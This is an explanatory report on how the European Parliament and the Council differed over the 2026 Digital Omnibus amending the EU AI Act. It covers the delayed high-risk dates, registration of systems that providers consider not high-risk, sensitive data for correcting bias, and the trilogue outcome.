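# How the European Parliament and the Council differed on the AI Act Omnibus before the trilogue of spring 2026

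## The AI Act, the proposal to amend it, and how each institution reached its position

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. On 19 November 2025, before most of the strict ones had started, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI ("the omnibus") to amend the Act. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, in which the governments of the member states sit, had to agree on the proposal. Each adopted its own version in March 2026. They reached a deal on 7 May, and the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline that had prompted it.

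### How the AI Act sorts AI by risk

The AI Act sets stricter rules for AI that poses a higher risk of harm to society, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline* (2026) of AI policy. The Act bans a few practices and allows high-risk systems only if they meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems mainly have transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated images so that people can recognise them. The law firm Kennedys noted in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the Commission's proposal left these risk categories unchanged. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies use to build many other systems.

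Most of what Parliament and the Council went on to argue about concerns high-risk systems, and a system can become one by two routes.

One way an AI system can count as high-risk is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* gave the fields as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because hiring is on the list, whatever else the program does. These systems are called stand-alone. However, a provider may conclude that its system, despite working in a listed field, handles only narrow or preparatory tasks and is therefore not high-risk.

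The other route runs through Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one (a part that performs a safety function), and if the product needs an outside check before sale. These are the embedded high-risk systems. Annex I has two sections. Section A covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, where the AI Act applies directly alongside the product law. Section B covers sectors such as civil aviation and cars, where the AI Act applies mostly through later rules for each sector.

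The Act divides its duties among the companies involved. A provider develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses it professionally. For example, a firm that writes a hiring program is a provider, and a bank that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer. Importers and distributors also have duties, as the law firm Cooley noted in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), but the omnibus talks were mainly about providers and deployers.

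By November 2025, the AI Act's bans and its duties for general-purpose models already applied. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include requirements on data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The duty to mark AI-generated content was due to apply on the same day. The rules for high-risk systems embedded in products were due to apply on 2 August 2027.

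### Why the Commission proposed the omnibus

The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms. For instance, it requires a system to be robust but sets no numerical threshold. Harmonised standards, written by European standards organisations, are supposed to supply the technical detail, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the law. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator. Some systems also need a check by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. A country that has not yet set up its authority cannot designate notified bodies or enforce the rules.

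The memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reported that consultations had found delays in naming national authorities and assessment bodies, and a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools. It warned that the delays could raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation. Neither Parliament nor the Council disputed this. Both kept, word for word, Recital 2 of the omnibus (recitals are the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law), which attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and late national preparations.

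Respondents to the Commission's consultations disagreed about what to do about the delay. The Commission received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring of 2025, 513 to a call for evidence that autumn, and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), reports that business representatives asked for later dates, while campaign groups and citizens saw no need for them. Small companies mostly wanted guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

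The Commission also had a political reason for the proposal. In February 2025 it had promised to cut regulatory burdens in all policy areas, partly in answer to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, and the heads of government kept asking for further cuts. By March 2026 the Commission had put forward ten "omnibus" packages, on subjects from farming to chemicals. The AI proposal belongs to the seventh. The late standards explain why the Commission reopened the high-risk dates, but not everything else in the proposal. For example, the Commission also proposed to drop the duty to train staff, which does not depend on harmonised standards.

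Niestadt puts the proposal's possible savings in administrative costs at up to €429.5 million a year. The largest single estimated saving, €222.75 million, would come from the change to staff training. The delay, which got most of the public attention, would save between €68 million and €204 million.

The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options to compare. "Technical" fits some of the amendments, such as dropping a compulsory template for monitoring plans, but fits the rest poorly. Niestadt notes that under the institutions' agreement on law-making, initiatives in the Commission's work programme should as a general rule come with an impact assessment. There was also another option to compare on the most important point, the dates, which the Council presidency put forward nine weeks after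 the proposal came out.

In outline, the Commission proposed to:

- tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028;
- replace companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff with a duty on governments and the Commission to promote it;
- end the registration of systems that providers consider not high-risk;
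- let more companies process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias;
- give generative systems already on the market six more months to mark their output;
- widen the supervisory powers of the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models;
- extend relief for small and medium-sized companies to small mid-caps, which have just outgrown that category;
- expand testing in real-world conditions and in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI under an authority's eye.

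### How a mandate and a trilogue work

The omnibus went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must adopt the same text. They can send drafts back and forth for up to three readings, but they usually negotiate first and vote afterwards.

Parliament and the Council each begin by adopting a mandate, their opening position for the talks. The Council often calls its mandate a general approach. Once both have adopted one, the trilogues can start. In these meetings, Parliament's negotiators and the Council presidency try to agree on a single text, with the Commission present. Negotiators do not have to keep to every word of their mandate, because a deal requires compromise, but they must bring the result back to the people who gave them the mandate.

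The working document for these meetings has four columns, for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the agreed text. The version of 8 May 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), runs to 228 pages. Most rows record differences about as minor as the one in Recital 3, where the Commission wrote of the "effective" application of the rules, the Council chose "effective and simple", and Parliament chose "effective, simple and uniform". The agreed text uses Parliament's wording.

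A trilogue deal is provisional. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), the member states' ambassadors confirmed this one, and the presidency could then promise Parliament by letter that the Council would approve the text if Parliament adopted it at first reading. Parliament's final vote therefore replaces its mandate, as noted in a footnote to its June resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The March amendments now have no legal force, but they show what Parliament wanted before it had to bargain.

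### How the Council reached its mandate

Cyprus took over the Council's six-month rotating presidency in January 2026. The Cypriot diplomats had little time, because the amendment would move a deadline of 2 August and had to be in force before then. They hoped for a mandate by March or April, the news agency Agence Europe reported in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council launches technical work on simplifying AI Act*. On 9 January, the Commission presented its proposal to the Antici Group on simplification, the working group of national officials responsible for the detailed work.

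Over the next eight weeks the presidency wrote three drafts. It explained the first in a note of 23 January, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026). That draft reversed several of the Commission's main proposals. It set fixed dates for the high-risk rules, "in the interest of legal certainty and predictability for the market". It also restored the duty to register systems that providers consider not high-risk, though with less information to file, and the condition that companies may use sensitive data to counter bias only where strictly necessary. On this last point the presidency followed the EU's data protection authorities, who had criticised the Commission's version.

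National governments responded with 226 pages of comments. Agence Europe, in *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*, read them as a sign that governments wanted to regain control over the most sensitive points, and the later drafts support that reading, especially on the AI Office. The first draft had already put the AI Office's powers of investigation in the law itself, whereas the Commission had planned to settle them later. The second draft, which the presidency explained on 13 February in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), set out those powers in more detail and gave national authorities more say. It also made clear that providers and deployers of high-risk systems would still have to train their staff. Twenty-one governments commented on that draft.

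The third draft came with a note of 6 March under the same title. By then the presidency had listed fields in which national authorities would keep supervision, including law enforcement, border management and finance. It had also postponed the deadline for national sandboxes and added a duty on the Commission to write guidance for makers of products covered by Section A of Annex I.

A major element, the ban on non-consensual AI-made sexual images, entered the Council's text only the following week, as MLex reported in *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026). The ambassadors endorsed the mandate on Friday 13 March.

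The Council of the EU said in *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence* that governments had "broadly maintained the thrust of the Commission's proposal". That is fair for the purpose of the omnibus and the length of the delay, but less accurate for the details. Before the first round of comments, the presidency had already reversed the Commission's position on registration, sensitive data and how to set the dates.

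### How Parliament reached its mandate

In Parliament, the internal market and civil liberties committees handled the omnibus together. Each had a rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through Parliament and helps to negotiate it. The internal market committee's rapporteur was Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, and the civil liberties committee's was Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew Europe.

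Kokalari and McNamara described their work differently. In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote in June, Kokalari said that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and spoke of cutting red tape. McNamara spoke of legal certainty, preserving the Act's architecture and strengthening protections where possible. The mandate had to give each side something for both of them to defend it, so it included both lighter duties for products with their own safety laws and a ban on "nudifier" apps.

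The committees adopted their joint report on 18 March, five days after the Council's mandate, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 26 March with 569 votes in favour, 45 against and 23 abstentions, and largely confirmed the committee text, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). Parliament had taken the same position as the Council on the high-risk dates, so one of the biggest departures from the Commission's proposal was settled before the talks began. The first trilogue took place on the day of the plenary vote.

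### From the first trilogue to the law

By 15 April the negotiators had settled some rows in the four-column table, mainly technical ones, as Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus*. On 17 April the Council's secretariat issued a revised mandate, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), for the ambassadors' meeting of 22 April. The Council column in a table from May may therefore contain wording that was not in the mandate of 13 March.

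Observers expected a deal in late April. It slipped because the two sides could not agree on Annex I and the products it covers, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explained in *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* (2026). They settled in the early hours of 7 May, and the remaining steps went to plan:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 May | The ambassadors confirm the deal |
| 2 June | Parliament's two committees approve it, 93 to 4 with 15 abstentions |
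| 16 June | Parliament adopts it, 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | The Council adopts it |
| 24 July | The Official Journal publishes it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 27 July | It enters into force |

### Why support in Parliament fell

Between the two plenary votes, support for the omnibus fell by 146 votes, while abstentions rose by 151 and votes against by only 12.

Most of the 174 abstentions came from the right. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), on the vote-tracking site HowTheyVote, records 62 from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), 51 from the Patriots for Europe and 22 from Europe of Sovereign Nations, a total of 135. The Patriots had first tried to have Parliament reject the deal, but lost that vote by 468 to 135, with 51 abstentions.

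Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that all three groups, and Renew, complained that the simplification did not go far enough. Renew still mostly voted for the deal. Piotr Müller announced the ECR's abstention in the debate on 15 June. The ECR Group had made the same complaint after an earlier vote on the omnibus, when it called the outcome "a necessary but insufficient step" in *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, but it had supported that outcome. The complaint alone therefore doesn't explain the abstention, and the reason was probably the text of the deal. Under Parliament's mandate, many kinds of products would have had lighter duties, but the deal clearly exempted only machinery. One of the amendments that the ECR tabled in June would have tied the high-risk label to a genuine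 safety function, which also suggests that the group objected to the text. In his reported remarks, however, Müller spoke only of simplification and support for AI development.

The Greens and The Left had the opposite objection. They saw no need to reopen the AI Act at all and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though both welcomed the ban on nudification apps. Of the Greens who voted, 35 out of 46 backed the deal, while 31 out of 41 in The Left opposed it.

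Members' votes also varied by nationality. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained and 7 voted in favour. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) found that the French members of Renew and the Socialists mostly abstained, although each group as a whole voted in favour by more than four to one.

### The two mandates compared

The table shows each institution's position in March 2026, before negotiations began. "Agreed" means both wanted the same rule in substance.

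| Provision | The two mandates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Both set the same fixed dates | Agreed |
| Registration of systems that providers consider not high-risk | Both restored the duty in a simpler form | Agreed |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Both required strict necessity; Parliament redrafted the conditions | Agreed in aim, not in wording |
| Relief for small mid-caps | Both extended it; Parliament made small changes on fines | Agreed in aim, not in wording |
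| AI literacy of staff | Parliament kept a softer duty on all providers and deployers; the Council kept training duties for high-risk systems only | Disputed |
| Sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Both added a ban, with different scope and exceptions | Agreed in aim, not in wording |
| Extra time to mark AI-generated content | Six months for the Council, three for Parliament | Disputed |
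| Deadline for national sandboxes | The Council added a postponement to 2 December 2027 | Disputed |
| Supervision by the AI Office | The Council accepted a larger role but reserved several fields for national authorities | Agreed in aim, not in wording |
| AI in products with their own safety laws | Parliament wanted lighter duties under the AI Act; the Council offered guidance | Disputed |

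## Fixed dates for the high-risk rules

Parliament and the Council largely agreed on when the high-risk rules should start to apply. Both kept the two final dates in the Commission's proposal and removed the mechanism that could have brought them forward.

### The Commission's conditional start

The Commission wanted the rules to wait until companies had the tools to follow them. Its mechanism covered Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. As the four-column table records, it would have worked like this:

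1. The Commission would judge whether "adequate measures in support of compliance" with Chapter III were available.
2. If they were, it would adopt a decision confirming this.
3. The rules would start six months after the decision for stand-alone systems, and twelve months after it for embedded systems.
4. If there was no decision, or if it came too late to make a difference, the rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

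A decision could therefore make the rules apply earlier than the final dates, but not later. To do so, it would have had to come before 2 June 2027 for stand-alone systems and before 2 August 2027 for embedded systems, because the respective intervals of six and twelve months would otherwise run to the final dates or beyond.

The proposal did not define "adequate". One recital listed measures that the support "may include": harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can write itself when standards are missing) and Commission guidelines. The Commission could therefore have decided that guidelines were enough while the standards were still unfinished. A company would have had to guess both when the support would be ready and when the Commission would consider it ready.

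### What the change meant for two products

Parliament's mandate deleted the decision and both intervals, leaving only the final dates. The Council's mandate did the same, and its March version already contained the fixed dates before the April revision. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, reported the dates at the time and explained that both institutions wanted to remove uncertainty about when the rules would take effect.

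Take a program that ranks job applicants, which is a stand-alone high-risk system, and a camera system that stops lift doors from closing on people, which is a safety component of a product under the EU's lift law. Suppose the Commission had found the support adequate on 2 December 2026. The table counts each delay from the original date.

| Version of the law | Hiring program | Lift door system |
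|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal, with an early decision | 2 June 2027 (10 months' delay) | 2 December 2027 (4 months' delay) |
| Commission's proposal, with no decision | 2 December 2027 (16 months' delay) | 2 August 2028 (12 months' delay) |
| Both mandates | 2 December 2027 (16 months' delay) | 2 August 2028 (12 months' delay) |

In this example, the fixed dates give the maker of the hiring program six more months than the Commission's version, and the maker of the lift system eight more. Companies could only gain from the change, because they got the latest dates the Commission would have allowed and knew them in advance. The rules could no longer start before those dates, so the change could only hurt job applicants and lift passengers.

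Both mandates set the same date for the lift system, but the duties would have differed. Parliament wanted most of the duties for such products to come through the products' own safety laws instead of directly from the AI Act.

### Why governments and members of Parliament preferred fixed dates

In January, the Council presidency had proposed fixed dates for legal certainty. Several governments returned to the subject in February, in their written comments on the second draft. Denmark agreed with "definitive deadlines" and wrote that a targeted extension should remain the main objective of the omnibus. Ireland called fixed extensions "essential to provide legal certainty for all stakeholders". Members of Parliament also wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026).

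With a fixed date, providers know when the rules will start and can plan how to test a hiring program, document it and arrange human oversight. If the date were conditional, a cautious company would prepare early for a start that might be a year away, while a less cautious one would wait and then have six months to do everything.

Finland wanted companies and public bodies to know well before August 2026 which requirements they would face, and it opposed adding new bans to the omnibus because they might delay it. The negotiators added bans anyway, and the omnibus took effect only days before the original August date. Until July, a provider of a stand-alone system could not be sure that it had until December 2027 to comply.

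Some governments also wanted more time to set up national supervision. Ireland asked the Council to consider a German suggestion to extend the deadline, which had passed on 2 August 2025, or at least to have the Commission wait before taking legal action against governments that missed it. The request was awkward because the omnibus gives late national preparations as one reason for delaying the high-risk rules. The Council's text did not change the deadline.

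### Differences in the operative text

Although the dates matched, the two mandates did not amend Article 113, which sets the AI Act's starting dates, in quite the same way.

The difference with the most practical effect is that Parliament exempted Article 6(5) from the delay and the Council did not. That provision requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, with practical examples. It belongs to Section 1 of Chapter III, so delaying the whole section also delays the duty to publish them. This is part of the problem that Denmark, a Council member, had raised when it complained that guidance on the high-risk requirements would be postponed together with the requirements. Denmark asked for the guidance at least six months before the requirements start.

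The Council replaced the old date for embedded systems, while Parliament left it in place. Article 113(c) starts the rules for these systems on 2 August 2027. The Commission had proposed adding a new point with the 2028 date without changing point (c), and Parliament followed it. The amended article would then have contained two dates for the same systems. A court would probably have applied the newer one, but the Council's text avoided the question.

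The Council also specified that Articles 102 to 110 apply from the day the omnibus enters into force. Most of these articles amend other EU laws, such as the one on civil aviation, so that the Commission takes the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. The Commission and Parliament had left a placeholder for the date on which "this Regulation" enters into application, which could mean the AI Act or the omnibus.

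### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) covers high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start. The mandates differ here only in a corrected cross-reference, but the provision they share gives the delay a larger effect than the change in dates alone.

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules did not apply to a system already on the market before 2 August 2026 unless its design later changed significantly. The Commission proposed replacing that date with the date the high-risk rules start, so the delay would also extend the exemption. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected. Under the original Act, a hiring program first sold in October 2027 would have had to meet the requirements from the first day. Under the omnibus, it would be exempt as long as its design does not change significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities.

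A recital that both institutions kept word for word explains that the exemption applies to a type and model, not just the units already sold. If a company has lawfully sold one unit before the rules start, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without any new certification. A significant design change ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply in full, including with the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements).

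How much the exemption matters depends on how often providers redesign their systems. Companies that sell hiring software update it often, and sooner or later an update will probably count as significant, while a lift component can stay in production unchanged for years. The fixed dates may encourage companies to launch products shortly before the rules start, because they know exactly when the exemption closes. Under the Commission's mechanism, an early decision would have closed it sooner and with less warning.

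Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have a separate compliance deadline of 2 August 2030, which applies whether or not the design has changed. The omnibus did not move that date, so for stand-alone systems the time between the start of the rules and this deadline shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

### Criticism of the delay

The people whom these systems assess lose the most from the delay. Someone who applies for a job in early 2027 may be ranked by a program whose provider does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. According to Niestadt's briefing, campaign groups and citizens told the Commission in 2025 that they saw no need for later dates. On the proposal as a whole, the EU's data protection authorities supported streamlining the Act in January 2026 but called for stronger safeguards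 for fundamental rights, as a chronology on the legal news site Mondaq (2026) records.

The European Parliament and the Council replied in a recital of the final law, the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They argued that the lack of standards, guidance and national authorities put the effective application of the rules at risk, and that costs could rise too much to justify keeping the original date. By this reasoning, rules that started in August 2026 would have protected people less than they seemed to.

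This argument is convincing for enforcement, since in a country without a working authority nobody would have checked the hiring program or fined its provider. It is less convincing for the requirements themselves. A provider can test its data for errors and arrange human oversight without a harmonised standard, though at greater cost and with less certainty of satisfying a regulator. Some companies would have done so because the law required it. EU data protection law continues to apply in the meantime, but it does not impose the same technical requirements on the provider.

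The reply also does not explain the exemption for systems sold during the delay. Late standards are a reason to give a provider more time to comply, but not obviously a reason to let it sell the same model indefinitely without complying. The original Act had the same kind of exemption, but the omnibus extended it to another sixteen months' worth of new stand-alone systems and another two years' worth of embedded ones. The figure for embedded systems is larger than their delay because the original Act used the same cut-off, 2 August 2026, for both kinds.

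Other critics think that the rules are too heavy and that the omnibus should have changed them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels had only bought itself more time. (She puts the delay for stand-alone systems at seventeen months. It is sixteen.)

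Denmark's comments suggest that the aim was to give companies more time. If companies struggle because the standards are late, they need more time, and reopening the requirements would have made it harder to pass the law before August. Standards bodies would also have had to write standards for requirements that were still changing. Inside Privacy similarly judged that companies would benefit in the near term from extra time and a clear date, while their duties might change little in substance.

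That answer works only if the missing standards are the real problem. Raposo thinks they are not, and a company that finds the requirements excessive in 2026 will probably still find them excessive in December 2027. The final law lightened some duties, mainly for AI in products, but kept the core requirements for systems such as the hiring program. The criticism is fair on that point, but the Commission had set out to make the existing requirements easier to apply, not to reduce them.

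### The agreed text and the state of the standards

Under the agreement of May 2026, the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for embedded ones. The agreement includes Parliament's exemption for Article 6(5), so the Commission's duty to publish guidelines on classification is not delayed with the other rules. It also includes the Council's replacement of point (c), although the table of 8 May still had a note for Parliament to check that row. The rule on systems already on the market is the same as in both mandates.

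Both institutions had also wanted to put some pressure on the Commission to have the support ready. Parliament added a recital asking it to do so "in due time", to avoid further delays. In its recital, the Council only described timely support as important. The agreed text combines the two recitals. A recital does not bind the Commission in the way an article does. The articles on the dates no longer link them to the standards, so the rules will start whether or not the standards exist.

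Some of the promised guidance will still arrive late. Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. Parliament wanted the Commission to publish guidance on these plans by 2 February 2027, ten months before the rules for stand-alone systems start. The agreed deadline is 2 September 2027, which leaves three months, although Denmark had asked for six.

According to an overview that the European Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write harmonised standards for the high-risk rules by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed that too. One standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development.

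Makers of embedded systems are also waiting for further standards documents. Under the final law, the Commission is to request these for companies that must follow both the AI Act and a product safety law. The documents are supposed to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, most of which did not exist yet in October 2026.

Given the state of the standards, the choice between a conditional start and a fixed one may have made little difference. A conditional start would have changed the date for stand-alone systems only if the Commission had declared the support adequate before June 2027, about seven months after the first standard appeared. For that to happen, the remaining standards would have had to come much faster than the earlier ones, or the Commission would have had to accept guidelines as a substitute. Otherwise the rules would have started on the same dates Parliament and the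 Council wrote into the law.

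## Company duties the Commission wanted to loosen: registration, bias data and staff training

Besides delaying the high-risk rules, the Commission wanted to permanently loosen three requirements: registration of systems that providers consider not high-risk, limits on using sensitive data to counter bias, and AI training for staff. Parliament and the Council resisted the first two changes but disagreed about the third.

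The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) criticised all three plans in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard noted in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI update* (2026) that the Council's mandate reflected some of their concerns.

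Some companies supported the Commission's changes. The German AI association KIBV (2026) had campaigned against the registration duty and the general training duty, and it called the changes "meaningful steps".

### Registering systems that providers consider not high-risk

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system in an Annex III field from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

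- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that converts CVs into a uniform layout could qualify, because that is a narrow procedural task. A program that ranks the applicants could not qualify, because ranking people by their abilities is a form of profiling, and a system in an Annex III field that profiles people is always high-risk.

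The provider itself assesses whether its system qualifies, and nobody has to approve the result. The original Act therefore requires the provider to write down its assessment before it sells the system and to show it to a national authority on request. Under Article 49(2), the provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database. The public can search most of this database, but entries on systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section.

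The European Commission wanted to keep the written assessment and delete the registration duty. It argued that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk.

However, a written assessment in a company's files only helps an authority that knows to ask for it. Suppose the maker of the ranking program wrongly concludes that the program only does preparatory work for a human decision. Without a register, an authority might hear of the program only through a complaint, and rejected applicants often don't know that a program ranked them. The authority could use a register to look up the hiring systems whose makers claim the exemption, and ask for the assessments where the claim seems doubtful. Article 80 of the Act, which deals with wrongly classified systems, allows authorities to use the register for such checks.

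The EDPB and EDPS (2026) advised against the deletion because they worried it would "significantly undermine accountability" and tempt providers to avoid public scrutiny by claiming the exemption without good reason.

A provider that denies its system belongs to an Annex III field files nothing under any version of the law, so the register misses such systems. Filing is probably a small burden for a single system, since the provider has already written the assessment, but the work adds up for a company with dozens of minor tools. That is a reason to shorten the form, as Parliament and the Council decided to do.

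Both mandates kept the registration duty in Article 49(2). They used the same words to explain that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but that the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. The Council presidency had restored the duty in January, so Parliament probably borrowed the Council's wording.

The simplification concerns Section B of Annex VIII, which lists what a provider has to file. The original list has nine items:

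1. the provider's name and contact details;
2. the same details for anyone who files on the provider's behalf;
3. the same details for the provider's authorised representative, if it has one;
4. the system's trade name and any other reference that identifies it;
5. its intended purpose;
6. the condition in Article 6(3) on which the provider relies;
7. a short summary of the reasons why the system is not high-risk;
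8. whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled;
9. the member states where it is available.

Both mandates wanted a shorter list of information for providers to register. An entry would still have to identify at least the provider and the system, because Article 49(2) requires both to be registered. The most useful items for outsiders are the condition under which the provider claims the exemption and its reasons for doing so, which let readers judge whether the claim is plausible. An authority needs these items less, because once it knows that a system exists and that its provider claims the exemption, it can request the full assessment, which the provider must keep in any case.

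The agreement of May 2026 drops the Commission's deletion and adopts the recital shared by the two mandates. The law firm A&O Shearman had predicted this in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), when the trilogues began. The exemption in Article 6(3) applies from 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for stand-alone systems, so providers will probably not have to file these entries before then.

### Sensitive personal data for finding and correcting bias

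Checking whether a hiring program ranks applicants of a certain ethnic origin lower than others usually requires knowing each applicant's origin. EU data protection law counts ethnic origin among the "special categories" of personal data, along with health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few others. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies. One exception covers cases where another law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

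Article 10(5) of the original AI Act gave such a permission to providers of high-risk systems. They could use special categories of data to detect and correct bias, but only where this was strictly necessary, and they had to meet six conditions:

1. other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
2. technical measures limit the re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
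3. only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access;
4. no other party receives the data or gains access to it;
5. the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
6. the company's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The Commission moved this permission to a new Article 4a, lowered the threshold from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For these added groups, the text required that the processing be "necessary and proportionate", but the clause meant to apply the safeguards to them lacked a verb, so companies could not tell whether all six conditions applied.

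There is good reason to include more companies, because systems outside the high-risk group can also discriminate and deployers often hold data that the provider lacks. For example, a bank that uses a hiring program has its own applicants' files, while the firm that wrote the program may never see them. The bank may test the program for bias, but the fourth condition bars it from passing the sensitive data to the provider, who is often the only one able to correct the program. All three institutions kept that condition word for word.

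#### What the data protection bodies advised

The EDPB and EDPS did not reject the extension. As the law firm Reed Smith reported, they accepted that undetected bias can harm society as well as individuals. They also recalled that processing special categories of data is in principle forbidden, so exceptions must be narrow. They asked for two limits:

- The law should keep the test of strict necessity. The reason, according to the legal journal eucrim, was to prevent broad or abusive use of the exception, particularly for systems that are not high-risk.
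- Companies should be able to use the data only in clearly limited situations where the risk of harm from bias is "sufficiently serious".

EU law on police data also uses the phrase "strictly necessary", and the Court of Justice has read it as requiring an especially rigorous check. In practice, the condition on other data already rules out many of the same uses, because a company that could find the bias with anonymised data may not use sensitive data under either threshold. "Strictly" probably matters more for how much data a company may use and how long it may keep looking. For example, a company might defend collecting the ethnic origin of every applicant for a year as necessary because a larger sample gives a more reliable result, but under strict necessity it would have to explain why a smaller sample would not do.

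#### How the two mandates differed

Both mandates restored the strict necessity standard, but Parliament's did so less consistently. The table shows the wording of Article 4a and its recital from the four-column table.

| Point | Commission | Parliament | Council | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for providers of high-risk systems | Necessary | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
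| Threshold for everyone else | Necessary and proportionate | Necessary | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| What the company's records must justify | Necessity | Necessity | Strict necessity | Strict necessity |
| Examples of systems outside the high-risk group | None | None | Scoring of permit applications; fitness apps | Scoring of permit applications |

Parliament's article required providers of high-risk systems to show that the processing was "strictly necessary", while everyone else had to show only that it was "necessary". The difference was probably a drafting slip, because Parliament's recital used "strictly necessary" for both groups. But a company could still have argued that the two phrases meant different things, and a recital cannot overrule an article. If that argument had succeeded, the looser test would have applied to the companies that most worried the data protection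 bodies.

Otherwise the two mandates set the same rules for the newcomers, who would have to meet all six original conditions. This corrected the Commission's faulty clause. The bias they look for must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Both institutions added that this applies especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a small bias can grow with each round in a hiring program that learns from its own earlier selections.

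This list only partly follows the advice of the EDPB and EDPS. It limits the kinds of harm that qualify but sets no minimum severity, so a slight negative effect on a fundamental right would be enough if the processing is strictly necessary.

Both institutions also specified that the extension does not oblige anyone to look for bias. The maker of a fitness app, for example, is allowed but not required to test whether its advice suits women less well than men. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty under Article 10 to examine their data for bias.

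#### The Council's examples and the early start

The presidency's February draft extended the permission to other systems without giving an example. In its comments on that draft, Finland said it could support the recital. The Council later added two examples. One was software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias can effectively bar some groups from public services. The other was fitness and wellness apps that are not medical devices, where bias can skew advice in ways that affect people's health. The Council predicted that companies would seldom have grounds to use the permission, because systems that are not high-risk pose lower risks.

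The agreement keeps the example of permits but drops the fitness apps and the prediction that such cases would be rare. These cuts don't change the article itself, so makers of fitness apps can still rely on the permission, but without a recital that mentions their product. Authorities that want to refuse can no longer cite the prediction.

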